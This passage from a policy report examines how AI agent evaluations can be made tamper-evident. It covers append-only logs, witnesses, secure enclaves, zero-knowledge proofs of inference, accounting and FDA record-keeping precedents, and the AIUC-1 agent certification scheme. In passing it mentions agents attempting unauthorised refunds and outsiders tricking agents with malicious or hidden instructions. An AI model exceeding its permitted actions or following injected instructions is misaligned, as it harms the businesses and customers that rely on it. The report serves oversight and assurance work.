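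A commitment is not evidence that the test was good or that nobody leaked it to the developer. The evaluator could also commit to 20 tests and open only the one on which its client did best. To prevent this, the evaluator can enter every commitment in an append-only record and account for all of them. It also risks being unable to open its own commitment if it loses the salt or saves the file again with even one extra space.

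### False entries

A log's hash is equally valid whether the log is true or false. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it, and that issuers can make false statements by accident or on purpose. An evaluator could therefore invent a run and obtain a valid receipt for it.

If the evaluator preregisters a test by entering its plan, the agent's configuration and the commitment to the scenarios in the record before testing, it cannot quietly replace or backdate them. The testing software can also write each step to the record as it happens, which leaves less time for editing than a weekly upload. An auditor can then compare a random sample of the logs with the model provider's own copies of the requests and replies, if the provider has kept them.

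These checks are much less effective if the evaluator and the provider agree to lie. A second evaluator could repeat the test, but only while the same model is still available.

### Missing runs

An evaluator can also leave true entries out of the record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of their statements, and advise relying parties not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This advice makes an unregistered certificate harder to use, but it does not reveal failures that the evaluator never registered. The evaluator that reports only the best of ten runs would still have a valid receipt for that run.

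The evaluator can partly close this gap by registering each run under a consecutive number before it starts. Every start must have a matching entry for the result, the error or the decision to stop. If the record has a start for run 48 but no matching entry, an auditor can ask what happened to that run.

An evaluator that wants to cheat will not register the start either, so the auditor also needs the provider's usage records. Suppose the 747 runs in the fictional May record used 9.2 million tokens, but the provider's bill for those dates shows 16.5 million. The recorded runs averaged about 12,300 tokens each, so the unrecorded 7.3 million would cover about 590 more runs. That is close to the 600 final runs in a full test, and the evaluator would have to say whether it ran a second test.

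This remedy has unsolved weaknesses. The evaluator could use a second account or the client's account. If the agent runs on an open model, the evaluator can run it on its own computers, and no outside company will have a billing record. If the developer is also the model provider, it may share the evaluator's interest in hiding a failure. A contract can require access to all accounts and hardware records, but an auditor cannot easily prove that it has seen every one.

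### Different records for different readers

The operator of a record could keep two versions. The shop might see a tree in which the September retest failed, while its insurer sees one in which the retest passed. Each version would have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and say that people therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

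Readers can discover the fraud by comparing tree heads, but a shop and its insurer may never think to do so, and witnesses can do it for them. Suppose there are three witnesses, and readers accept a tree head only if two have signed it. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so the operator can get both versions accepted only if a shared witness signs two conflicting tree heads. To withstand one dishonest witness, readers could require three signatures out of four, because any two groups of three would share at least two witnesses.

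AI evaluation does not appear to have an established group of witnesses. Rival evaluators, insurers and government institutes could all serve as witnesses with little computation, since each check involves a few hashes. It is less clear who would choose them, or what should happen to a certificate if they refuse to sign.

Witnesses also cannot recover a lost file. If the evaluator deletes a run log, the hash in the tree shows that a log existed but not what was in it, so an independent party has to hold a second copy.

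### Erasing personal data

The fictional evaluator tested the refund agent on a copy of the shop's order database, so the run logs may contain real customers' names and addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. An append-only record is designed to reveal any erasure, and copies held by witnesses or custodians could make erasing the data impossible.

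The usual solution is to keep the logs elsewhere and put only their hashes in the shared record, as SCITT allows. The evaluator can then delete a log without breaking the tree. But a plain hash may still identify someone. For example, a modern graphics card can hash all of the roughly ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds to find a match. The evaluator should therefore salt each hash and delete the salt along with the log. It could also encrypt each log with a separate key and destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Regulators may still regard the remaining data as personal in some cases, so an evaluator would need legal advice before relying on either method.

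A dishonest evaluator could also delete an embarrassing log and cite a customer's erasure request as the reason. An evaluator that hashes personal details separately from the rest of the log can delete a name and address while keeping the agent's actions and the grade. It can then add an entry recording what it deleted, when, why and who approved it. An auditor may still be unable to tell whether the deleted details mattered, for instance if the agent treated customers differently because of their names. Testing with invented customers avoids most of this problem, provided they are realistic enough.

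### Running the test in secure hardware

An evaluator can guard against false entries more directly by using a secure enclave, which is hardware that produces evidence of what it ran. The double-blind pilot at Google DeepMind used one mainly to keep secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also uses one to link a test result to the exact model and test used.

The software checks and uploads work much as in the pilot. After the test, the enclave releases a single overall result and publishes an attestation, a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A customer who later uses the model inside another enclave can get a signed confirmation that the reply came from the model that received that result.

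Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. They tested a small Llama model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
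| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of using the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices it lists give a ratio of about 48. The lower ratio matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, which is $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. Speed may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

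Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs ran 4–8% slower with the security features on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown on the later B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they compared the same machine with the features on and off.

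Everyone still has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the test.

The design also lets a developer test a compressed version and deploy the full model. The attestation proves that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their general knowledge scores were 7.5 points apart, though the setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

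An attestation does not solve the problem of missing runs either. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that interrupt the service from their threat model, so whoever controls the machine might stop a test that was going badly and start again. The evaluator would still need to register each run before it began. Because the enclave releases only one overall result, a company could not see which scenarios its agent failed unless the auditor wrote the test code to report them.

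### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so readers do not have to trust a chip maker. In 2024, South and colleagues gave the first full demonstration for evaluations of many kinds of AI model.

The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy, and runs the test in the normal way. For each answer, the developer then generates a proof that a model with a particular hash gives that answer to that question. A reader checks the proofs and works out the score. The developer can keep the individual answers private by adding a proof that covers only the final score. If a user later suspects that the provider has switched models, the user can challenge the provider to prove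 that a particular reply came from the model with the same hash.

South and colleagues' most demanding example was a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file. A 100-token reply would have taken about 77 hours, unless several computers worked in parallel. Checking a proof took less than three seconds. *DiFR* (2025) reports that another system took about as long per token for a model with seven billion parameters, and judges such methods impractical for everyday use.

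Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the 9.2 million tokens in the fictional May test would cost about $144. The proofs are large, about 135 megabytes each, and are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and recommends the system for open models and for auditors.

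Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, whose own system is an alternative, FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. It also does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

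Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because the usual arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. This changes the model a little. In one of Solberg's tests, the new version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't cover the original, and the evaluation would apply only if the company deployed the version that the evaluator tested.

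*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system's full proof on a model with seven billion parameters. The guarantee is weaker, because a single check could miss an error elsewhere in the calculation.

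Even a flawless proof of every model reply covers only part of an agent's test, because the customer's messages, the order records, the scaffold's decisions and the payments come from other software. An evaluator could give the model a false order record, and the proof of the model's reply would still be valid. It might be more practical to run the scaffold, the test environment and the grader in secure hardware, and to require a mathematical proof only when someone disputes that a particular reply came from the tested model.

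## How could append-only records be made mandatory?

An append-only record protects readers only if the evaluator keeps one, and an evaluator with something to hide has little reason to do so voluntarily. American regulators have faced the same problem with accountants, stockbrokers and drug-testing laboratories. Their rules restrict what each profession may do to its own evidence, and past violations show where such rules are weak.

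### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as Enron's accounting problems emerged and the SEC began to ask questions, Andersen's managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, which was to keep what supported the final audit and throw away the rest. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails until 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and that August the firm gave up auditing public companies.

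In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, though the firm had already collapsed. The trial judge had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court also observed that document policies of this kind are common in business.

Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (July 2002) made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. It also required auditors of public companies to keep their work papers for five years. Deliberately violating this requirement carries up to ten years in prison and is easier to prove than obstruction because it doesn't depend on an investigation. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight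 Board (PCAOB), which writes and enforces the detailed rules for auditors.

### Four rules on altering evidence

Auditors follow PCAOB's *AS 1215*. Stockbrokers follow SEC Rule 17a-4, listed as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follow 21 CFR Part 11, whose central clause is in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*. Laboratories that run safety tests on animals, plants or microorganisms to support a product's approval follow the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987).

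| Rule | Duty when a record changes | Time limit | Retention | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1215 | No deletions after the file closes; each addition has a date, a name and a reason | File closes within 14 days of the report's release | Seven years | Fines, bars and loss of registration; prison under section 802 for deliberate destruction |
| Rule 17a-4 | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can restore the original | From the record's creation | Three or six years for most records | SEC penalties |
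| Part 11 | A time-stamped audit trail; the earlier entry stays readable | At each change | As long as the record itself | The FDA need not accept the record in place of paper |
| Good Laboratory Practice | The original entry stays readable; each change has a reason, a date and a name | At each entry; all raw data in the archive by the end of the study | Two years after the product's approval or five after submission, whichever is shorter; two years after other studies end | Refusal of the study; disqualification of the laboratory |

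### How an auditor closes the file

AS 1215 requires the audit file to be understandable to an experienced auditor with no connection to the job. The file must show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. It must also contain any significant evidence against the auditor's conclusion and records of disagreements in the team. An AI evaluator with the same duty would have to keep the logs in which the refund agent overpaid, even if it later decided the scenarios were unfair.

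In May 2024, the PCAOB voted to cut the time auditors have to close the file from 45 days to 14. According to Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, auditors now work electronically and need less time, and a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. The largest firms had to comply first. For the rest, the limit applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so many will first have to comply in early 2027.

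An auditor who abandons a job before issuing a report must still close the file within 14 days of stopping and keep it for seven years. AI evaluation needs a similar rule, because a client could cancel a test that was going badly and hire another evaluator.

If an auditor learns after the deadline that the file doesn't show whether someone carried out a check, the auditor has to demonstrate with "persuasive other evidence" that someone did, and an oral explanation is not enough. Under the same rule, an evaluator could not just tell an insurer that it had tested refunds above £50 but forgotten to save the logs.

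### Altered work papers

In December 2024, the PCAOB permanently revoked the registration of the accounting firm Raines & Fischer, barred three of its partners, and imposed fines totaling $465,000. The firm's staff had created and changed work papers before inspections in 2020 and 2022, and hid this by changing computer clocks and printing documents to PDF. Two months later, the PCAOB permanently barred Heber Maughan, an audit partner who had given PCAOB staff altered papers from eight audits. Some had false sign-off dates, and Maughan had changed others more than two years after the deadline.

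In a smaller case, the accounting firm Goldman & Co. released an audit report on 30 March 2023, and its file was due to close by 14 May. On 31 May the PCAOB told the firm that it would inspect the audit. Between 6 and 22 June, staff changed 28 work papers and added four, according to *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules* (Bramwell, 2025). The firm paid $25,000. In all three cases the respondents settled without admitting or denying the findings.

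A written ban evidently does not stop people from editing records when their software still allows it. CPA Practice Advisor's *CPA Barred, Audit Firm Fined by PCAOB for Quality Control Issues* describes another firm whose weak controls let a partner change and backdate papers long after the files should have closed. An append-only record with outside witnesses would have made these alterations much easier to prove. If Goldman & Co. had given a witness a hash of its file on 14 May, an inspector could have compared it with the file in June, and changing the firm's own clocks would not have changed the witness's date.

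An append-only record would not have exposed the false work papers in a case the PCAOB announced in January 2026. Jeffrey Hoskow, an audit manager at Zwick CPA, took the previous auditor's work papers, replaced that firm's name with Zwick's, updated the year and added sign-offs. He did this shortly before the file closed, according to the disciplinary order in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes Zwick CPA, Firm's Owner, and a Manager*. A ban on later changes therefore did not apply, and a hash of the finished file would only have preserved the false papers. An AI evaluator could similarly change the model version in its May logs and file them as a September test. To catch this, someone has to compare the two sets of logs or check the new ones against the model provider's usage records.

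These sanctions also depend on a regulator looking for and pursuing violations. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 28 PCAOB enforcement actions over auditing in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. According to Thomson Reuters, the board's July 2026 order against a Hong Kong firm was its first since January. The firm's work papers for one audit did not show who had done or reviewed any of the work.

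### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

Rule 17a-4 long required stockbrokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to use an audit trail instead, according to SEC staff. Suppose an evaluator had to follow this rule and corrected a score from 183 to 184. With unalterable storage, it would save the correction in a second file and the original would remain. With an audit trail, it could edit the original file, but the system would log the change, when it was made and who made it, and keep enough information to restore the 183.

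The second option is more convenient, but a reader has to trust whoever runs the system. Under both options, the rule relies on regulators' access to the records and does not require an outside witness to hold a hash of them. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must sign a promise to provide any record that regulators reasonably request, and to download it for them if the firm fails to. A cloud company that stores the records must promise not to impede an examination.

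Stockbrokers have also avoided the rule by communicating outside the official system. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had sent business messages on personal phones. The firms had not kept most of those messages. An AI evaluator could similarly use a second account to keep work out of the official record.

### How the FDA refuses evidence

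Part 11 requires the computer itself to log who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. The duty has existed since 1997, but Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* calls it "one of the most under-implemented requirements" in the industry's computer systems. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it generally did not intend to enforce the audit-trail clause itself, although companies still had to obey other record-keeping rules.

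Good Laboratory Practice is a more useful model for AI evaluation because it also addresses unreported studies. Each laboratory must keep a master schedule of every study it conducts, with the product, sponsor, start date and current status. If a laboratory begins four studies of a drug and reports only one, an inspector can see this from the schedule. A quality assurance unit whose members take no part in the study keeps a copy of the schedule and checks the final report against the raw data.

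The FDA can enforce this without fining anyone. It will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses an inspection. It can also disqualify a laboratory if violations have damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures have not worked or probably would not. The FDA may then presume that all the laboratory's studies, including earlier ones, are unacceptable, and require any company relying on one to show that the problem did not affect it. This gives drug companies a strong reason to choose a laboratory with good records.

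A company could abuse the refusal of evidence by hiring a careless laboratory, then welcoming its disqualification if the results were bad. The regulations therefore provide that a refusal does not release the company from any other duty to submit the study's results.

### The position of AI evaluators

The international network's voluntary guidance does not forbid evaluators to overwrite their logs, and it sets no retention period. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, is stricter about corrections and requires laboratories to protect their information systems against tampering and loss, but it does not require them to give hashes to an outside witness. The transparency log in the Attestable Audits prototype is optional. The logging rules in the EU AI Act mainly concern AI systems and the companies that provide or use them.

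The law against destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation applies to everyone in the United States, including AI evaluators. But it doesn't require evaluators to create a log, or to keep one that no investigator is likely to want.

A legislature could impose a fuller record-keeping duty, as Congress did after Enron. The FDA's approach may be quicker, since a regulator, government buyer or insurer could refuse to rely on an evaluation that lacked a proper record. None of them would need to license evaluators first. They would also have to require developers to disclose any evaluations refused on these grounds, because otherwise a developer could use a badly kept record to discard a failed evaluation.

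### A model duty

The duty in this table is this report's own combination of the older rules and the cryptographic methods, and no evaluator currently has to follow it.

| Matter | Model duty for an AI evaluator | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Enter the test plan, a commitment to the scenarios, the agent's configuration, the start and end of every run, every grade, and every report, correction and withdrawal | Laboratories' master schedule |
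| Timing | Enter the plan before the first final run, each start before the agent receives any input, and each ending and grade within 24 hours; close the file within 14 days of the report, or of stopping work if there is no report | AS 1215 |
| Witnesses | Each day, obtain signatures on the record's latest tree head from three of four witnesses, none of which belongs to the evaluator, the developer or the client | None in the four rules |
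| Corrections | Add a new entry with the date, name, reason and a link to the original, which remains | AS 1215 and Good Laboratory Practice |
| Retention | Keep full logs for three years after the finding expires or the evaluator withdraws it, and everything else for at least seven years from the report; an independent custodian holds a second copy | Rule 17a-4 and AS 1215 |
| Inspection | Let the overseer examine and copy everything, including the model provider's usage records; give relying parties the number of runs, all corrections and proof that the finding is in the record | Rule 17a-4 and Good Laboratory Practice |
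| Breach | Explain late entries in the record; suspend a finding if there is an unexplained gap; for deliberate deletion or false entries, the overseer bars the evaluator and presumes its other findings unreliable until someone shows otherwise | Laboratory disqualification and PCAOB bars |

The entry at the start of a run should include the run's label, such as debugging or final, so that the evaluator cannot choose the label after seeing the score. Each abandoned run also needs a closing entry that states why it was abandoned.

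The two retention periods serve different purposes. Suppose the fictional evaluator reports in May 2026 and its finding expires in May 2027. It would keep the conversations until May 2030, which gives most customers enough time to discover a loss and challenge the test. It would keep the plan, scores, corrections and hashes until May 2033, so that an overseer could look for patterns across many tests. The seven-year period is a judgement borrowed from accounting, and no evidence yet shows which period is best for AI.

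The records need a custodian because evaluators can go out of business. Under Good Laboratory Practice, a laboratory that closes must transfer its records to the sponsor of the study. In AI, the sponsor is often the developer, which may have a strong interest in getting rid of the records.

Penalties should depend on how serious the breach is. If the witnesses' computers fail for a day, a late entry with an explanation is enough. But if a run has no recorded ending, the evaluator should have to produce other evidence of what happened, such as the provider's copy of the requests, before anyone relies on the finding again.

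### What it would cost a small evaluator

Append-only records would need little storage. The fictional May test had 747 runs, so recording a start, an ending and a grade for each would make 2,241 entries. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would take up about 72 kilobytes. The test used 9.2 million tokens, or roughly 37 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. A test that used 50 million tokens on each of 100 attempts would produce about 20 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store.

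Staff time would cost more. If an evaluator with four employees carries out 30 tests a year and needs one working day to check and close each file, the work takes up about 14% of one employee's working year. The firm also has to answer inspectors' questions and pay the custodian, and it has fewer clients to spread the costs over than a large accounting firm. If these costs are too high, the duty could reduce the already small number of independent evaluators.

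If a free testing tool such as Inspect wrote the entries automatically, evaluators would not each have to build their own system, and one group of witnesses could serve the whole field. Regulators could also give small evaluators an extra year to comply, as the PCAOB did with the 14-day limit. They should be less willing to let small evaluators register runs afterwards, because that would remove most of the protection against missing runs and save little work.

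### Clients' secrets

Witnesses never see the logs, but the number of entries could still hint at a developer's plans. If an evaluator is known to work mainly for one developer and adds 2,000 entries in a day, a rival may guess that the developer is about to release a model. The evaluator could hide the number of real runs by adding a random number of blank entries, each with its own salt. It could not later pass off a real run as a blank one, because the overseer can ask it to open any entry and can then check the hash.

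Inspection is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because an evaluator can't promise a developer complete confidentiality and also let an overseer read everything. The evaluator's contracts would have to allow for inspection from the start. The overseer would need secure facilities and its own duty of confidentiality, particularly for dangerous test items. If the developer owns the cloud service that stores the logs, it should have to promise not to impede an examination, as Rule 17a-4 requires of stockbrokers' cloud providers.

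Evaluators may also write less frank internal reviews if outsiders can read them. The FDA's rules exempt the quality assurance unit's findings from routine inspection, though the unit must sign a statement in the final report giving the dates of its checks. An overseer of AI evaluations could similarly exempt internal criticism, but not run logs, grades or corrections.

### Requests to erase personal data

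An evaluator that copied Rule 17a-4's audit trail exactly would have trouble complying with European privacy law. The rule requires the system to be able to restore whatever someone deletes, but if a customer of the refund shop had a valid right to erasure, the evaluator would have to delete the customer's address permanently. The model duty should therefore allow permanent erasure of personal details, as long as the evaluator records the deletion.

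Whether an evaluator may refuse a request to delete personal data depends partly on who imposed the retention period. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows refusal when EU or member-state law requires the organisation to keep the data. A retention period set by a contract, a voluntary standard or an American regulation would not qualify, although another exception might apply, such as the one for legal claims. A duty in European law would put the evaluator in a stronger position, but lawmakers would have to justify keeping real customers' details for so long when many tests could use invented ones.

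## What do certificates for AI agents require today?

Until a legislature or regulator imposes record-keeping duties on evaluators of AI agents, buyers depend on what private certification schemes require. The main scheme written for agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American start-up. Other schemes certify the organisation behind an agent or report on that organisation's security controls, and a supplier may hold several of these certificates and reports at once.

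### What AIUC-1 contains

The 15 July 2026 release has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC included them with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to the data its task needs |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders try to trick the agent with malicious instructions |
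| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from making unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each kind of major change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have and often others that it "may" have. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a support service, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Some entire requirements are also optional, including those for documents that explain the system to outsiders and for a quality management system.

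AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Under the standard, the company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the rate or value of its transactions, and track its tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional (a "may"). The fictional shop could therefore drop its rule that a person approves refunds above £50 and still meet this requirement, as long as it kept some cap on payments, for which the standard sets no maximum.

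The evidence can be operational, legal or technical, such as policies, contracts, settings and test reports, and it varies in strength. For the two requirements on society, the main evidence is the underlying model developer's results from testing for dangerous capabilities. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can submit those results without running new tests.

### Logs and named people

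Requirement E015 is that companies log their agent's activity. They should record inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, and store the logs with access controls and "appropriate retention periods", which the standard does not define. They may also record the full chain of an agent's actions, including the details of each tool call and any human approval. Making the logs tamper-evident, so that an investigator can detect gaps, deletions and reordering, is also optional.

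In an April 2026 copy of the requirement, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, the typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or storage settings, which the company provides every 12 months. A screenshot shows that logging was on when someone took it, but it is poor evidence that logging stayed on for the rest of the year. HITRUST, an American security certification organisation, more specifically requires each AI system log to include the exact input and output, the time, the user's account, where the request came from and the model version.

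The company keeps these logs, which record the agent at work. AIUC-1 covers an evaluator's run logs, which are separate records, in much less detail. Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These tests cover malicious inputs, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks that customers define, invented information and tool calls. The company should keep the scope, results and any remedial action for each test. For tests with malicious inputs, it should also keep the test cases, methods and system behaviour, and restrict access to them.

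The standard doesn't require a complete log of every run, a list of the runs the tester started, or a minimum retention period for these records. A second evaluator might therefore be unable to reconstruct the test. Companies also fix the faults that testers find, and their agents are retested before they receive a certificate. This improves the agents, but if the tester reuses the same scenarios, the company may have fixed only the faults those scenarios revealed. The standard has no rule on using new scenarios in a retest.

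Its rules on accountability are more concrete. Requirement E004 requires companies to decide which changes need formal approval and to name the person who approves each kind. Examples of such changes include a new model, a material change to the main prompt, the addition or removal of a safeguard, and a 10% rise or fall in results on the company's own tests. After the provider's update, the fictional refund agent lost only five points but fell below its pass mark. A company that relied on the 10% example alone would not have sent that change for approval.

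Companies should also write plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly invented information, and make someone responsible for each plan. The plan for breaches should include preserving logs for legal review. A relying party would then know whom to ask at the company after a failure. The standard does not similarly require the tester to name the people who ran and checked the tests.

### From scoping to certificate

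UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in March 2026. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) describes the certification as "conducted by Schellman", an American accounting firm. But according to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report.

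| Step | Who does it | What happened, or would happen, for UiPath |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The company, using AIUC's scoping method | The certificate covers agents in three products: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot |
| Technical tests | AIUC | AIUC ran the agents through adversarial scenarios |
| Repairs | The company | UiPath would fix any faults that the tests found |
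| Audit of controls | An auditor that AIUC has approved | Schellman gathered the evidence and wrote a report |
| Decision | AIUC | AIUC reviewed the material and issued the certificate |
| Retests | AIUC | At least every three months |
| Reassessment | The auditor and AIUC | Every year |

According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which holds a certificate, the whole process takes four to ten weeks and the certificate is valid for 12 months.

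AIUC-1 evaluates agents on more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026). A buyer also needs to know how many of those scenarios test the risk it cares about. Suppose 100 of them involve payments. An agent that makes an improper payment 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance of completing all 100 without making one, and the remaining scenarios would not help detect the problem.

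### Which release, and which agent?

AIUC revises its standard quarterly, so a 12-month certificate can be three or four releases behind by the time it expires. The image-generation company Recraft (2025) announced its certificate on 22 December 2025. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security testing company Mindgard, mentions a revision in January 2026 that clarified requirements and added controls for voice agents. AIUC also merged two accountability requirements into others in the first quarter of 2026.

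Control numbers also change between releases. In the April copy of E015, E015.2 covered log storage and E015.3 covered protection against tampering. By July, E015.2 covered the record of an agent's full chain of actions, E015.3 covered storage, and E015.4 covered tamper protection. An audit report that lists E015.3 as "met" could therefore refer to a tamper-evident log or to an ordinary one with a retention setting, depending on the release.

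AIUC publishes a changelog, which lets a buyer trace such changes if it knows which release the certificate applies to. The July requirements do not require the certificate to name that release. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that a bank's assurance record identify the version of the criteria, the exact configuration, and the date and scope of testing. An AIUC-1 certificate should include the same information.

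The agent may also change between tests. If AIUC tested the refund agent in mid-July and the model provider updated the model on 1 September, the shop might run an untested configuration for six weeks, until the next quarterly test in mid-October. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after changes to its model, prompts, tools, permissions or approval thresholds, but AIUC-1 requires only internal testing and approval of the changes the company itself has classed as important. It also sets no consequence for the certificate if an agent fails a quarterly retest.

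A platform certificate raises a further problem, because UiPath's customers configure their own agents. AIUC told the Board that certifying a provider does not by itself demonstrate that a particular use is "appropriately configured and controlled". A shop that buys a certified refund agent and raises its refund limit to £5,000 has to check the reconfigured agent or pay someone else to.

### What a buyer can see

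The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security standards, has let companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public STAR registry since 30 June 2026. The Alliance's *Listings for UiPath* is an example. The mark shows buyers that a certificate exists. The entry is not an independent check on AIUC's work, because the Alliance also contributed to the standard.

Under requirement B003 of AIUC-1, companies should limit what they publish about system configurations and performance metrics, because attackers could use it. The risk is real, but it hardly justifies withholding an overall pass rate or the number of scenarios.

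B003 does not prevent a company from showing a customer the full report in confidence. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He recommends reading what the testers did under safety and society, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements. Buyers should also ask about the pass mark. Under the July requirements, testers must define their scope and methods, but there is no set score that an agent has to reach.

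### Who holds a certificate, and who may audit

Recraft, UiPath and the customer-service company Intercom were among the first companies to get a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, followed in May. In November, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Most of these companies claim to be the first in a category of their own, so buyers can learn little from the claim about how they compare with competitors.

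Schellman became the first approved auditor on 3 February 2026, six weeks after Recraft announced its certificate, so at least one certificate predates the current division of work with an approved outside auditor. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval, names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors. The British Standards Institution (BSI) now also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

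More auditors give companies more choice and should shorten waiting times. But AIUC still runs the technical tests whichever auditor a company hires, so having more auditors doesn't provide a second opinion on an agent's behaviour.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. The accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

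Unlike a certificate, SOC 2 has no public register and results in a private report, according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. In the report, the accountant gives a clean opinion, an opinion qualified by specific exceptions, or an adverse opinion, or declines to give one. A Type 2 report also describes the accountant's tests and their results, so a customer who obtains it can see more of the method than a registry mark shows. But Zeltser points out that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions in a customer's email.

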